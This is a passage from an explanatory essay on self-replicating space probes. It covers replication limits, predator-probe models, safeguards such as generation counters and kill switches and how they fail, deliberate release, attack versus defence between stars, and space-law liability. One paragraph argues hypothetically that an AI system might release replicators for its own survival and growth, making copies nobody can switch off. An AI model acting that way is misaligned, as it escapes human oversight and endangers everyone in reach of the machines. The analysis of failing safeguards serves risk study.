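The first copy takes 500 years to build, a copy in the 20th generation about 1,600 and one in the 40th about 15,000. By the 45th generation the machines have less than a tenth of their original function and can no longer build a copy. If stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, they cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000, and never get past 225 light-years.

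The 5 per cent loss is an assumption, and Kowald admits that engineers could in principle build a probe that avoids this decline. He argues that nobody would want to. Greater accuracy means adding inspection equipment and rejecting more parts, which slows copying. Explorers who live for at most a few thousand years would prefer quick results from nearby stars to a design that still worked after a million years.

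Ellery replies in *Technosignatures* that machines could maintain their accuracy through precise measurement and calibration. This is a good answer to Kowald's toy model, because a machine could measure length with light of a known wavelength, which is the same in every generation, instead of copying its parent's ruler. The model also treats all machines of one generation as equally good. In practice, some copies would be better made than others and would leave more descendants.

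Even if Kowald is right, the decline would come too late to protect the Solar System. A population that doubled with each generation would reach nearly 18 trillion machines by the 44th generation. His economic argument is also about explorers with limited budgets, and someone who wanted the machines to spread forever would have different priorities.

In *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, Ashworth (2022) re-examines the claim that such probes must fail after a certain number of generations. He considers growth rates, propulsion, the size of the seed economy and the motives for launching the probes. *Technosignatures* cites him for the point that expansion continues as long as the machines replicate faster than they fail.

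That condition matches the growth law, but it does not refute Kowald, who expects each generation to replicate more slowly than the last. If machines in his model wore out after 5,000 years, the 33rd generation would take slightly too long to build and the spread would stop there. If calibration kept the copying time at 500 years, the same machines could keep replicating indefinitely. The disagreement is therefore about whether copying would stay accurate, which nobody has measured over even a few generations of machines built from raw material.

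### Predator probes

Mutant probes that prey on other probes might also limit replication, as Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed in 2005. Taking apart a finished probe might use less energy than mining and refining rock, so a mutant that took probes apart could have an advantage.

Forgan tested the idea with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, applied to a network of 500 stars. For one star, ignoring travel to and from its neighbours, his basic case is:

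change in prey = 0.6 × *N* × (1 − *N*/20) − 1.333 × *N* × *P*

change in predators = *N* × *P* − *P*

*N* and *P* are the numbers of prey and predators in thousands, and their rates of change are per million years. Without predators, the prey would level off at 20,000. With predators, both populations rise and fall before settling at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. The predators therefore keep the prey 95 per cent below the number the star could support, but they cannot eliminate the prey, because predators starve when prey become scarce.

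Forgan also varied the prey's growth rate, the number each star could support and the rate of travel between stars. Some of these populations kept fluctuating, but large numbers of prey survived. He concludes that predators would not clear the Galaxy of probes. *Technosignatures* reaches the same conclusion and cites a later model by Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*.

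Wiley had doubted that predators could catch their prey. The original probes spread outwards at top speed and stop only to copy themselves. Predators have to make the same stops, and they start later from a single point, so they would stay behind the frontier. He acknowledges that this argument weakens once the prey have filled the Galaxy and nowhere is left for them to go.

Forgan's numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how fast such machines would breed or hunt. His model also leaves out predators that eat other predators, whose presence would probably help the prey. For a mass escape, it matters more that a predator probe is itself a replicator that has evolved beyond its design, so the safeguards would already have failed if predators appeared.

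### Counting generations

Ellery and Eiben take the idea of layered safeguards from the Royal Navy, which protects its ships with several rings of air defence. Each layer should catch what the others miss. This works well only if the layers fail for different reasons, which is hard to arrange when a single controller runs several of them.

One safeguard is a limit on the number of generations. Most human cells can divide only about 50 times, partly because telomeres, the protective caps on their chromosomes, get shorter at each division. Ellery's 2022 design imitates this with a row of blank magnetic memory cells. Before each round of copying, the machine physically removes one memory cell from its own row, and its offspring inherit the shortened row. When the memory cells run out, copying stops. This is more robust than lowering a counter in software, because a software error cannot put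 a removed cell back.

If each machine builds *r* copies in each of *i* rounds, the final population is:

*P* = (1 + *r*)^*i*

Starting from one machine, if every machine makes two copies per round, there are about 1.6 million machines after 13 rounds. If every machine makes one copy per round, it takes 20 or 21 rounds to reach a similar number. The replication limit has to be exact, because with two copies per round each extra round triples the population.

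Freitas and Merkle point out that limiting the number of generations is not a complete safeguard unless the number of offspring in each generation is also limited. If Ellery's machines built three copies per round instead of two, 13 rounds would produce 67 million machines. Ellery therefore adds a second counter, such as a toggle switch, to stop each machine after two copies. If that counter jammed, the machine could keep copying itself without ever shortening its row. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells often reactivate the enzyme that rebuilds telomeres.

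Building one copy per round would avoid the problem because the row of cells would be enough. Ellery prefers two because the population grows more per round. But if a machine builds its copies one after the other, 13 rounds of two take as long as 26 rounds of one. The simpler design would then reach its target sooner and more safely.

Ellery's last layer of protection is a computer virus stored in each machine. If a machine began a third copy in one round, the virus would reprogram the machine's neural networks to output only their own settings. He rejects the simpler method of setting every connection to zero, because metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits. However, the virus depends on the machine detecting the third copy, so a counter stuck at one might never trigger it.

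Freitas and Merkle also describe expiry dates, after which a clock permanently disables copying. The date would have to be the same for the whole population. If every new machine received a fresh 20-year lifetime and copied itself once a year, the population would keep growing even though each machine eventually stopped copying.

All these limits have to work across an entire population. Suppose each new machine has a one-in-a-million chance of an inheritable fault that disables its counter. A population of 1.6 million would then have an 80 per cent chance of containing at least one such machine. Its descendants would keep replicating after all the others stopped on schedule, and could match the original population in another 13 rounds. Reducing the chance of a fault in each machine to one in a billion would lower the overall risk to about 0.16 per cent.

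### Protecting the instructions

Error-correcting codes make inheritable faults less likely by adding redundant data that lets a machine detect and repair damage to its instructions. The simplest method is to store several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, voting among three copies reduces this to about three in a trillion. Five copies, the number Ellery and Eiben suggest, would reduce it to about one in 10^17.

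Error-correcting codes that use less memory include the Hamming code, which adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single error among the seven. A Reed–Solomon code can repair a burst of neighbouring errors, such as those caused by a scratch. Spacecraft already combine such codes, and Ellery and Eiben propose nesting several layers of them.

These codes are the best-tested safeguard on the list, but most of the experience with them comes from storing and transmitting data. The voting calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A faulty copying head could write the same mistake into all five, and the vote would then return the wrong answer. A code can also add errors when there are more than it can correct. Given two errors in one seven-bit block, a basic Hamming decoder changes a third bit and treats the result as correct.

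The hardware also limits how much redundancy is practical. Ellery wants to store the instructions in magnetic memory because it resists radiation and a replicator could make it from lunar materials. The read-only version holds about 2.5 million bits per cubic metre at the densities he uses, which date from the 1960s. A billion bits would fill 400 cubic metres, and five copies would fill 2,000. Modern manufacturing might make the memory considerably smaller. If it doesn't, the instructions would have to be much shorter.

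Ellery and Eiben also discuss instructions so brittle that any change would leave a machine unable to copy itself, much as Tipler had suggested. Experiments with Avida, a simulated world of self-copying software, indicate that something that can copy itself cannot necessarily evolve. It would be much harder to show that every possible change to a real machine's instructions was fatal.

Ellery and Eiben also propose fixing the settings of the machines' neural networks so that the machines cannot learn new behaviour. They would stop the machines from sending messages to one another, to prevent them from pooling their computing power. But the circuits the machines make themselves would vary, so each network would need some adjustment after manufacture, which Ellery and Eiben admit conflicts with a ban on learning. They also expect error correction to slow evolution, but doubt that anyone could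 fully control the evolution that remained. They consider partial control more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of safety.

### Withholding materials, instructions and parts

The remaining safeguards leave people in control of something the machines need. Ellery and Eiben propose two kill switches for a lunar replicator. The first is salt, which people would send from Earth because the Moon has little sodium or chlorine. People could stop the shipments, and without salt the machines could not make clear glass, silicone or the magnets for their motors. The second is a central supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, mined from asteroid deposits near the lunar south pole.

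This kind of kill switch does not rely on the machines to carry it out, so a software fault would not disable it. But it would only stop new copies from being made, and existing machines would keep running until they wore out. The machines could also keep copying themselves with stockpiled salt or salt recovered from old equipment, since the proposed chemistry already recycles much of what it uses. As the population grew, central supply points would become bottlenecks, giving the operator a reason to build more of them or relax control.

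Whether the switches work also depends on location. Ellery and Eiben say that withholding salt would not work on Mars. Withholding nickel and cobalt would be a poor choice on many asteroids, where both are readily available. In a 2022 paper, Ellery accepts that only error correction, of the measures in the earlier study, would suit an interstellar probe.

Operators could withhold the instructions instead. In what Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, the machines receive each step from outside rather than storing a complete set of instructions. The remotely controlled lunar factory in NASA's 1980 study was an early version. The main advantage is that copying stops if the transmitter fails. An operator could also order every machine to disable itself permanently.

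However, one forged or mistaken command could reach every machine at once, so the operator would have to protect the transmitter from intruders. The safeguard would also disappear if the machines recorded the broadcasts and replayed them. Designers may be pushed to allow this over long distances, because a machine ten light-years away would wait 20 years for an answer to a question. An interstellar probe would therefore almost certainly have to carry its own instructions.

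Imported parts are the most practical safeguard for early industry, because the first replicators will probably need them anyway. Freitas and Merkle call this the vitamin architecture, after the nutrients that an animal needs but cannot make. They cite a simple formula for how much it would cost to keep closure below 100 per cent:

*A* = 1 / (1 − *C*)

*C* is the closure as a fraction, and *A* is the mass of finished machinery per unit of imported mass. At 90 per cent closure, one tonne of imports yields ten tonnes of machinery, so an operator could gain most of the benefit of local manufacturing while still depending on Earth.

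The same formula shows why an operator might give up this safeguard. At 99 per cent closure, a tonne of imports yields 100 tonnes of machinery, and at 99.9 per cent it yields 1,000. Each improvement would save money on launches and could look like ordinary engineering progress. A company might therefore reach full closure gradually, without deciding to remove a safety measure.

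## Deliberate release, and whether others could defend themselves

A company that drifts towards full closure would still prefer machines it can stop, but someone who releases replicators on purpose may not, and can leave out the generation counters, expiry dates and error checks. Publishing a safe design could help such a person, because removing the counter from a working replicator would be much easier than inventing a replicator.

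Other people could still withhold chips or refuse a launch, but this would not stop a state that makes its own chips and rockets, or a replicator that has already left Earth and can make all its own parts. The outcome would then depend on whether anyone could find and destroy the machines.

### Why someone might do it

Some people might want destruction for its own sake. The best-known example is Stross's armed probe, which Cooper describes in four steps in *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*. Someone builds a von Neumann probe. The probe travels to a star with plenty of planetary material and turns the planets into solar-powered computers that capture all the star's light. The computers search nearby stars for life, for example by looking for oxygen or artificial radio signals. If they find life, they fire lasers powered by the star's whole output, which could supposedly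 destroy an Earth-sized planet hundreds of light-years away in less than an hour.

"Destroy" here has to mean sterilise. Even a beam carrying the Sun's entire output would take about a week to break Earth apart. But it could boil away the oceans in about ten seconds if all its energy went into the water, so an hour would be ample time to kill everything on the surface.

The builders would probably die too, so threats of retaliation might not deter them. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive for destroying a galactic civilisation is a wish to end suffering on a vast scale.

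Stross was discussing what might stop civilisations from spreading between planets and stars. The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a galaxy policed by probes that only destroy would be unstable. Probes that sometimes switched to rapid growth in territory they controlled would eventually become very hard for the others to stop. Hanson's argument weakens Stross's scenario as an explanation for why we see no other civilisations, but potential victims would still be in danger, from fast-growing machines instead.

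One release would be enough. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes the same reasoning in the debate about missing aliens: if a single civilisation had sent out such probes, they should have reached every star by now. Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years and nobody has attacked the planet, so probes like the ones Cooper describes are probably not operating nearby. This is not evidence about what people might release in future.

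A government or company might instead use replicators to seize resources. It would want the machines to obey it, so it would probably keep secure command links and an off switch, and leave out only the cap on numbers. Everyone else would face a population that was just as unlimited and also protected by a powerful owner.

An AI system might release replicators to ensure its own survival or growth, even if it did not value these for their own sake, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and with copies that nobody can switch off. Such a system would have reason to make the copying accurate, since errors might give its descendants different goals, but no reason to limit the number of descendants. This argument rests on general reasoning about goals, not on observed behaviour in space, and the system would still have to get a replicator built and launched.

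### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

JordanStone extends the case about resources into a three-stage model. In the first stage, rivals compete to control Earth, using the most capable AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins, they compete for the Sun's energy by building a Dyson swarm. If nobody wins that contest either, they race to other stars. He guesses that the first stage determines about 70 per cent of humanity's long-term future and the second about 30 per cent, which leaves almost nothing for the third.

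He gives the third stage so little weight because whoever controls the Sun's energy could also control departures. He imagines one group sending a spacecraft to Alpha Centauri while another builds solar collectors at home. Lasers near Earth might push the spacecraft and later slow it down. The group with the collectors could block the beam during acceleration, leaving the spacecraft too slow, or during braking, so that it overshot its destination. Meanwhile, the collectors could power launches to thousands of other stars.

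If this is right, the most important replicators would be those that build power stations near the Sun, and the fastest starship would matter less. JordanStone also describes how such a contest might begin unannounced. In this scenario, AI speeds up robotics, national laws let companies sell what they mine in space, and one or two firms come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them starts turning asteroid material into solar panels to power more mining. That firm is about five years ahead by the time its purpose is obvious.

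### What a head start is worth

Delay sets back a rival builder as much as it does a clean-up fleet. If both sides grow at the same rate, the later one falls behind by another factor of two for every doubling time it waits. JordanStone calculates that a builder with a four-year lead would have expanded its collector area about 80-fold, and one with a five-year lead about 150-fold. A rival starting four years after a $500 million project would therefore have to invest $40 billion to catch up. A large government could afford that, but building and launching 80 times as much equipment before the leader doubled again would be harder.

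These figures imply a doubling time of about eight months, similar to the Mercury model's. With a five-year doubling time, a four-year lead would make the leader only 1.7 times as large, and the rival could catch up for less than a billion dollars. The claim that a small lead is decisive therefore depends on very fast copying, which nobody has demonstrated.

Even a large advantage might be temporary. The leader would eventually run out of sunlight or material, and a rival still growing could then close the gap. To win permanently, the leader would have to stop the rival from building. JordanStone suggests the leader could place collectors closer to the Sun and shade everything farther out. The rival could respond by moving its own collectors even closer, until one side's collectors overheated. The leader could also use its extra energy for lasers or missiles.

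It could do so long before the swarm was complete. A thousandth of a Dyson swarm, converting a third of the sunlight it received, would supply roughly six billion times as much power as humanity uses today. If the swarm doubled every eight months, it would be complete less than seven years after reaching that size. Rivals would have to act while the project still looked like a mining company with a large number of solar panels.

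### Objections to the decisive lead

One commenter objected that rivals would have the same technology. Machines able to build a Dyson swarm could presumably also multiply factories on Earth, so every major power would be racing to use them. A one-year delay might be decisive, so nobody would accept one. The commenter compared waiting to the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century.

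JordanStone replied that a weaker country might win by shifting its investment to space while the leading power concentrated on Earth. He listed circumstances that could help it: existing mines and factories in space, rivals too busy with their own survival, a willingness to spend far more than others would consider, or slow and secret growth until the project was too large to stop. These are possible exceptions to the objection, but they do not show that powerful governments would usually overlook such an opportunity.

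Another commenter, Tom, doubted that the contest would reach space, because he guessed that Earth has enough room for growth to give one side a decisive advantage first. Physical limits partly support this view. Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much power from sunlight as humanity uses, and a country that captured even a small part of that power could dominate its neighbours. The Sun's total output is about three billion times what Earth absorbs, but this would matter only if the contest on Earth were still undecided. JordanStone accepted that the stage in space might not matter very much, and said that a sufficiently superior AI on Earth could probably defeat the owner of a Dyson swarm.

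Secrecy is the hardest part to believe. JordanStone gives only about a 20 per cent chance that anyone could hide such a project, and not for long. He points out that collectors could be a few millimetres thick and almost invisible from Earth when edge-on, or could stay hidden in the Sun's glare. But collectors kept edge-on to Earth could not always face the Sun squarely, so they would lose power, and a telescope elsewhere in the Solar System could still see them.

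A sceptical commenter thought the industry required would reveal a secret project. Most of the necessary technology does not exist, and the groups working on its parts are separate and short of money. The commenter said they are as far from a self-replicating factory in deep space as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant. Closing that gap quickly would take a coordinated programme larger than Apollo. This is a strong reason to doubt that a project starting from nothing could stay secret, but a weaker one if a company had already built the factories openly for another purpose.

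The dates have even less support. JordanStone suggested that construction could start between 2035 and 2060, and that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build. When a reader asked where the construction time came from, he agreed that he had not justified it and called it "just the subjective opinion" of someone who had researched the subject. He had altered the Mercury model to include refining and to use asteroids, but he had not published the results, so nobody else can check them. He withheld them partly because the work was unfinished and partly because he worried that it might make such swarms look easier to build.

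He also mistook the Mercury model's five-year construction delay for its doubling time. He expects advanced robots to make collectors in days or weeks, unless they run short of something rare, such as materials for computers or argon for thrusters. The need to import these could then limit a Dyson swarm, as it would limit a lunar factory.

### The case for attack

The danger of a deliberate release depends most on whether space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a place takes fewer resources than capturing it. In June 2025, JordanStone argued that it is not, because a self-replicating probe could study a civilisation's defences and redesign itself to overcome them. He expected technology to keep favouring destruction, as it does with nuclear weapons, which could destroy any country within an hour even though countries take centuries to build. Defenders would also have to stop every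 attack, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

He acknowledged that most people he had discussed it with disagreed. The argument assumes that attackers can keep improving their weapons while defenders cannot keep improving their protection. But defenders could also redesign their equipment, and unlike a newly arrived probe, they would already have factories and energy.

Lukas, a commenter on the essay, replied to its list of threats one by one. On self-replicating machines, he noted that Stross's probe kills civilisations before they develop advanced technology, whereas an advanced civilisation could watch for weapons that replicators were building and destroy them before they became dangerous. On hostile AI and aliens, he said that JordanStone's conclusion depended on attack having the advantage, but his own best guess was that defence had it. He said only that he did not know much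 about several of the threats from exotic physics.

Lukas also gave a physical reason for favouring defence. An attacker has to concentrate energy on a very small area to destroy something at a great distance, so the target can protect itself by moving unpredictably. Suppose a space habitat is ten light-years from the attacker. The attacker sees where it was ten years ago, and a laser beam takes another ten years to arrive. If the habitat changed its speed by just one metre per second at the start of those 20 years, it would end up more than 600,000 kilometres from its expected position, about 50 times Earth's diameter.

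Lukas put the chance that attack has the advantage at less than 50 per cent, and stressed that this was only one argument. The argument applies much better to habitats than to planets, which cannot dodge. Very large solar collectors might also be too slow to move out of the way, and defenders who replaced them with smaller ones might lose much of their energy. Another reader of JordanStone's essay thought that a civilisation could defend itself against the probes, so the probes would not threaten its existence.

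### The case for defence

JordanStone later changed his mind, and when he presented the three-stage model he estimated that a defender would need only a fifth of the attacker's energy, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. His earlier essay gave a 75 per cent chance that released replicators would end a galactic civilisation, which is probably higher than he later believed.

Several of his reasons concern distance. An attacker 100 light-years away cannot know what defences its weapons will face when they arrive, and must then wait another 100 years to learn whether they worked. It therefore has to send enough force to defeat anything the defenders might have built by then. The defenders can respond immediately with local energy and material, and they may be able to replace damaged equipment with fewer resources than the attacker needs to destroy it.

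An attacker would also need more than one successful strike to take a star system. Defending spacecraft hiding outside the system could return and rebuild from the wreckage, so the attacker would have to send enough machines to hold the system. Clouds of debris around the system could absorb part of an attack and warn the defenders of the rest, because hitting one gram of dust at a tenth of the speed of light releases as much energy as about 100 tonnes of TNT.

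Defenders who saw an attack being launched would also have time to prepare, depending on its speed:

warning time = distance / speed of attack − distance / speed of light

The table shows the warning for an attack launched from ten light-years away.

| Attack | Travel time | Warning if defenders see the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at 1% of the speed of light | 1,000 years | 990 years |
| Probe at 10% of the speed of light | 100 years | 90 years |
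| Probe at 80% of the speed of light | 12.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Laser beam | 10 years | None |

A replicator is also at a disadvantage to a laser or missile because it has to slow down before it can mine anything. Braking takes a great deal of energy, which defenders might detect. A commenter on Overcoming Bias added that a hostile probe copying itself inside defended territory would give off more heat and become easier to find. Defenders might only need to delay it, because they could usually rebuild faster than it could receive reinforcements.

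Most of these advantages disappear if nobody is there to defend the system. JordanStone expects attackers to have the advantage for perhaps the first 20 years after settlers arrive, before the settlers can build even a basic Dyson swarm. He also thinks replicators would be much more dangerous if someone released them in uninhabited space and they had time to grow. If defenders have a five-to-one advantage, one defended star can hold off the full output of five similar stars, but replicators that had already taken six could overpower it.

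JordanStone thinks an attacker would find it easier to kill people than to capture a star's energy, because radiation can reach large areas and human bodies are fragile. A civilisation could therefore lose its population even if it kept control of its machines.

### A conflict inside the Solar System

A mass escape from Earth would probably begin much closer to Earth, where distance would give targets less protection. At 300 million kilometres, roughly the distance from Earth to parts of the asteroid belt, light takes about 17 minutes each way. A target that changed its speed by one metre per second would be only two kilometres from its expected position when a beam arrived. A small spacecraft could still dodge the beam, but a collector several kilometres wide could not.

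This would make it easier for people and replicators to attack each other. In the early years, people would have far more industry than the machines, which would have few factories and no reserves. But nobody has a fleet ready to destroy mining machines in the asteroid belt, and building and delivering one would take years. Lukas's advanced civilisation could destroy hostile weapons as they appeared, but humanity could not yet do this beyond Earth orbit.

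If the owner had released the machines on purpose, other governments would have to attack the property of a state or company that might retaliate on Earth. They might hesitate for political reasons until there were too many machines to destroy.

### What would decide it

To assess weapons, engineers would need to know how tightly a beam can stay focused over long distances, how quickly useful structures can move, and whether any weapon exists that no defence can stop. One hypothetical example of such a weapon is vacuum decay, in which space itself would change to a lower-energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light. If someone could cause it deliberately, local defences would not save anyone in its path.

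Whether telescopes can detect a replicator depends mainly on how small it can be and still work. As a population of replicators grows, it gives off more heat, so it should become easier to see. But better detection could also help attackers. Hanson fears that surveillance and travel technology will improve until attackers in the Solar System can find almost everyone. He thinks they might be able to map and track even 100 billion comets, which would leave survivors nowhere to hide.

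How much distance protects a site depends on how long its defenders arrive before hostile machines, compared with the time they need to build defences. If they need 20 years and the machines arrive five years after them, distance gives them little protection. A lead of 50 years would let them finish, unless the machines had spent those years multiplying around an empty star nearby.

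## What space law requires of a state whose machines replicate

Defences against replicators might take decades to build, so it matters whether states already have a legal duty to prevent a release. The main rules are in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds more than 110 states, including the United States, Russia and China. When diplomats negotiated it, every spacecraft was built on Earth. The treaty does not mention machines that copy themselves, but most of its duties would apply to a state whose company landed one on the Moon.

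### The duties in the Outer Space Treaty

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from appropriating any part of outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. A government therefore could not annex the ground its replicators had covered. Replicators would also have to dig up a lot of material, and it is less clear whether their owner may keep it.

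Article IV prohibits states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but a United Nations commission decided in 1948 that the term includes future weapons as destructive as atomic or biological ones. That definition would cover Stross's armed probe but not a mining machine, however much damage its descendants did, because nobody designed the mining machine as a weapon.

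The same article bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it does not ban conventional weapons in orbit. A state could therefore legally keep a conventionally armed fleet in orbit to destroy runaway replicators, but not station it at a military base on the Moon or test its weapons on an asteroid.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, whereas international law does not normally make a state responsible for everything its companies do abroad. The state must authorise its companies' space activities and continually supervise them. This duty lasts as long as the activity, which for replicators could mean as long as the population survives. But the treaty sets no standard of supervision, and it gives the duty to the "appropriate" state without explaining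 which state that is. If a company registered in one country launched a seed from another and controlled it from a third, each government might expect the others to supervise it.

Article VII requires each launching State to pay for damage its object causes to other states or their people. A launching State is one that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so one launch can have several. Under Article VIII, the state that has the object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it. American regulators could therefore give a company binding orders about an American machine on the Moon, and other governments would have no general right to seize it.

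Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to have due regard for one another's interests. A state that has reason to believe its planned activity could harmfully interfere with other parties' activities in space must consult them first. A state that expects such interference from another's activity can also request consultations. Neither rule gives anyone a veto. Both protect activities rather than places, so a replicator multiplying on an unused asteroid would not interfere with anyone's activities until someone planned a mission there.

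States must also avoid "harmful contamination" of celestial bodies, another term the treaty leaves undefined. People usually apply it to microbes and chemicals, but a state might argue that abandoned machines had contaminated the Moon too. The government responsible for the machines could reply that the duty covers only the study and exploration of space. Mining is a use of space, and the treaty usually mentions use separately from exploration.

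### The later treaties and planetary protection

The Liability Convention of 1972 sets different standards for damage on Earth and in space. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if nobody was at fault. If it damages another state's spacecraft, the launching state pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. The best-known claim followed the crash of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

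The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires a launching state to register every object it launches into Earth orbit or beyond, and to tell the United Nations the date and place of the launch, the object's basic orbit and its general function. States usually submit this information after the launch. "Mining equipment" would probably be an adequate description of a seed, and the convention does not require a state to disclose that the equipment can build more of itself.

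The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes much further. Its parties may not disrupt the existing balance of the environment on the Moon or any other body in the Solar System except Earth. They also treat natural resources there as the common heritage of mankind and have promised to set up an international system for exploiting them when this is about to become feasible. These rules would address runaway mining better than Article IX does. However, only 17 parties remained after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, and the United States, Russia and China never joined.

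Planetary protection means keeping life from Earth off other worlds, and any life from other worlds off Earth. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes a planetary protection policy that space agencies use as a guide to the contamination rule in Article IX. The 2024 edition sorts missions into five categories by destination and type. Missions to some asteroids have no special requirements, landers on the Moon need mainly documentation, and landers on Mars must meet limits on the microbes they carry.

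Because planetary protection policy deals with microbes and organic material, a sterile replicator could comply with it while covering a planet. The policy also categorizes a mission by where the spacecraft leaving Earth is going, so a seed bound for the Moon would have light requirements even if its descendants could later fly to Mars. Machines made in lunar furnaces would probably carry few microbes, so the contamination that the policy mainly guards against might never occur. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* does not consider replicators, but it already uses planetary protection as an example of a risk that present national and international rules manage inadequately.

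| Instrument | Binding? | Main weakness for replicators |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | Yes, on more than 110 states | No rule on copying, and several important terms undefined |
| Liability Convention | Yes, on about 100 states | Victims must prove fault for damage in space |
| Registration Convention | Yes, on more than 70 states | Records single objects, usually after launch |
| Moon Agreement | Yes, but on only 17 states | The leading space powers are not parties |
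| COSPAR policy | No, unless a government or agency makes it a requirement | Covers only biological and organic contamination |

Any state can also leave the Outer Space Treaty a year after giving notice, so a government planning a deliberate release could first free itself from the treaty's duties.

### Is a machine built on the Moon a space object?

Liability and registration both depend on a launch. A seed that leaves Earth on a rocket is a space object with at least one launching State. Its first copy, built on the Moon from lunar metal, was never launched from Earth. The treaties do not settle whether that copy is also a space object, and no court has had to decide. The Liability Convention specifies only that "space object" includes the object's component parts and its launch vehicle.

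The narrow reading of "space object" covers only things that someone has launched. A copy that nobody launched has no launching State, so no state has to register it or pay for the damage it causes under the Liability Convention. Nor does any state gain jurisdiction over it through a registry. The Registration Convention fits this reading well, since it requires states to report a date and place of launch, which the copy would not have. The result is hard to defend, because an owner could avoid liability by leaving all the dangerous work to the copies.

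Under the broad reading, the copies are part of the same space project as the seed. The best support for this reading is Article VIII, which protects the ownership of objects launched into space, "including objects landed or constructed on a celestial body". The drafters evidently expected people to build things on the Moon. An injured state could also argue that the Liability Convention exists to compensate victims, and that they should not go uncompensated because a machine was built locally.

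If the broad reading is correct, the seed's launching State is liable for every descendant, with no time limit, and must register them all. After 15 doublings, one seed would become 32,768 machines. That is nearly twice the number of satellites now operating, which is roughly 17,000 according to TechRadar's *'This will be a great asset to America and the world'*.

Article VIII supports the broad reading less than it first appears to. "Constructed" could refer to a base that astronauts assemble from parts brought from Earth, and the sentence is about ownership rather than liability. The narrow reading follows the definitions more closely, but a court might still choose the broad one because international law requires judges to consider a treaty's purpose as well as its wording.

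Imported parts would strengthen a victim's case. A chip launched from Earth is a component of a space object, and the Liability Convention covers damage caused by components. If a faulty American-launched chip steered a lunar copy into someone's equipment, the injured state could argue that the United States was liable, whatever the legal status of the rest of the machine. At full closure, nothing in the copy would have come from Earth, so this argument would fail. A company that stopped importing chips would give up a way to stop the machines, and victims would lose their clearest legal link to a launching State.

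The legal position would change again if a copy took off. Unlike American licensing law, the Liability Convention does not limit launches to those from Earth. A machine made on the Moon could therefore become a space object when an electromagnetic launcher threw it into space. No state has territory on the Moon, but a state that carried out or ordered the launch would be a launching State wherever the launch happened. It is less certain whether a private company's launcher counts as its government's facility, or whether any state has launched a machine that took off without an order.

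Article VI avoids some of these difficulties because it applies to activities instead of objects. If an American company started the population, the United States would have to supervise what the company did with it, even if the copies were not space objects. This duty is less useful to a victim than a right to compensation under the Liability Convention, because the victim would generally have to show that the United States had broken an obligation. The government might also argue that the machines were no longer the company's activity once it had lost control of them.

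The Moon Agreement addresses part of the problem. Its parties keep jurisdiction over their vehicles, equipment and installations on the Moon, and this rule does not mention a launch. The parties also recognised that more activity on the Moon might make detailed new liability rules necessary, but they have not written any.

### A third-generation copy damages a foreign lander

Suppose an American company lands a seed on the Moon, and a copy built three generations later drives into a Japanese lander. The lander is certainly a space object, but on the narrow reading the machine that hit it is not, so Japan could not use the Liability Convention. It would have to show instead that the United States had failed to supervise the company or to have due regard for Japan's mission. On the broad reading, the United States is a launching State, but Japan would still have to prove fault.

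Fault would be hard to trace through three generations of machines. Japan would have a good case if the company had skipped inspecting new copies. If the accident came from a copying error that had passed every reasonable check, the United States could argue that nobody was to blame. Japan might answer that releasing machines that could inherit defects was itself careless. The Liability Convention does not define fault, so the outcome would depend on what the two governments or a tribunal considered reasonable.

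Japan would also have to identify the machine. If two companies had bought the same design, their copies might look identical, and a register would help only if each copy had its own identifying mark. Japan would normally have one year from the accident, or from the day it identified the launching State, to make its claim. If negotiations failed, either side could ask for a claims commission, but its decision would be binding only if both had agreed to that.

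The convention covers injury and lost or damaged property. If the American machines surrounded the lander and blocked its sunlight without physically damaging it, Japan would have a much weaker claim for compensation. It would have to rely mainly on due regard and consultation, and its mission might already be over by then.

### Replicators leave on an unlicensed launch

Liability is clearer when replicators leave Earth on an unlicensed rocket. If the rocket takes off from a state's territory, that state is a launching State whether or not it gave permission. If the rocket fell on a foreign town, the state would have to pay for the damage even if it had done everything it could to prevent the launch. If the rocket or its cargo damaged a satellite, the victim would have to prove that the state was at fault, for example by showing that the government had left a launch site poorly guarded.

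In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket without permission. The FCC, the American radio regulator, had refused to license them because it feared they were too small to track reliably. India was a launching State because the rocket left from its territory, even though the missing licence was American. Swarm later paid a $900,000 penalty, but the satellites stayed in orbit. Such a penalty would deter some companies from launching a replicator, but it would not remove one already launched.

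Other governments might want to destroy the machines, but they would still have an owner, and a state that had registered them would have jurisdiction over them. The launching state could consent to their destruction, and it probably would if the launch had been illegal.

A government that destroyed another state's replicators without its consent might plead necessity, a rule of general international law that excuses a breach when it is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The plea would be strongest once the replicators threatened people or vital satellites, and weaker in the first years, when there were few machines and destroying them would be most likely to work.

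### Copies consume an asteroid

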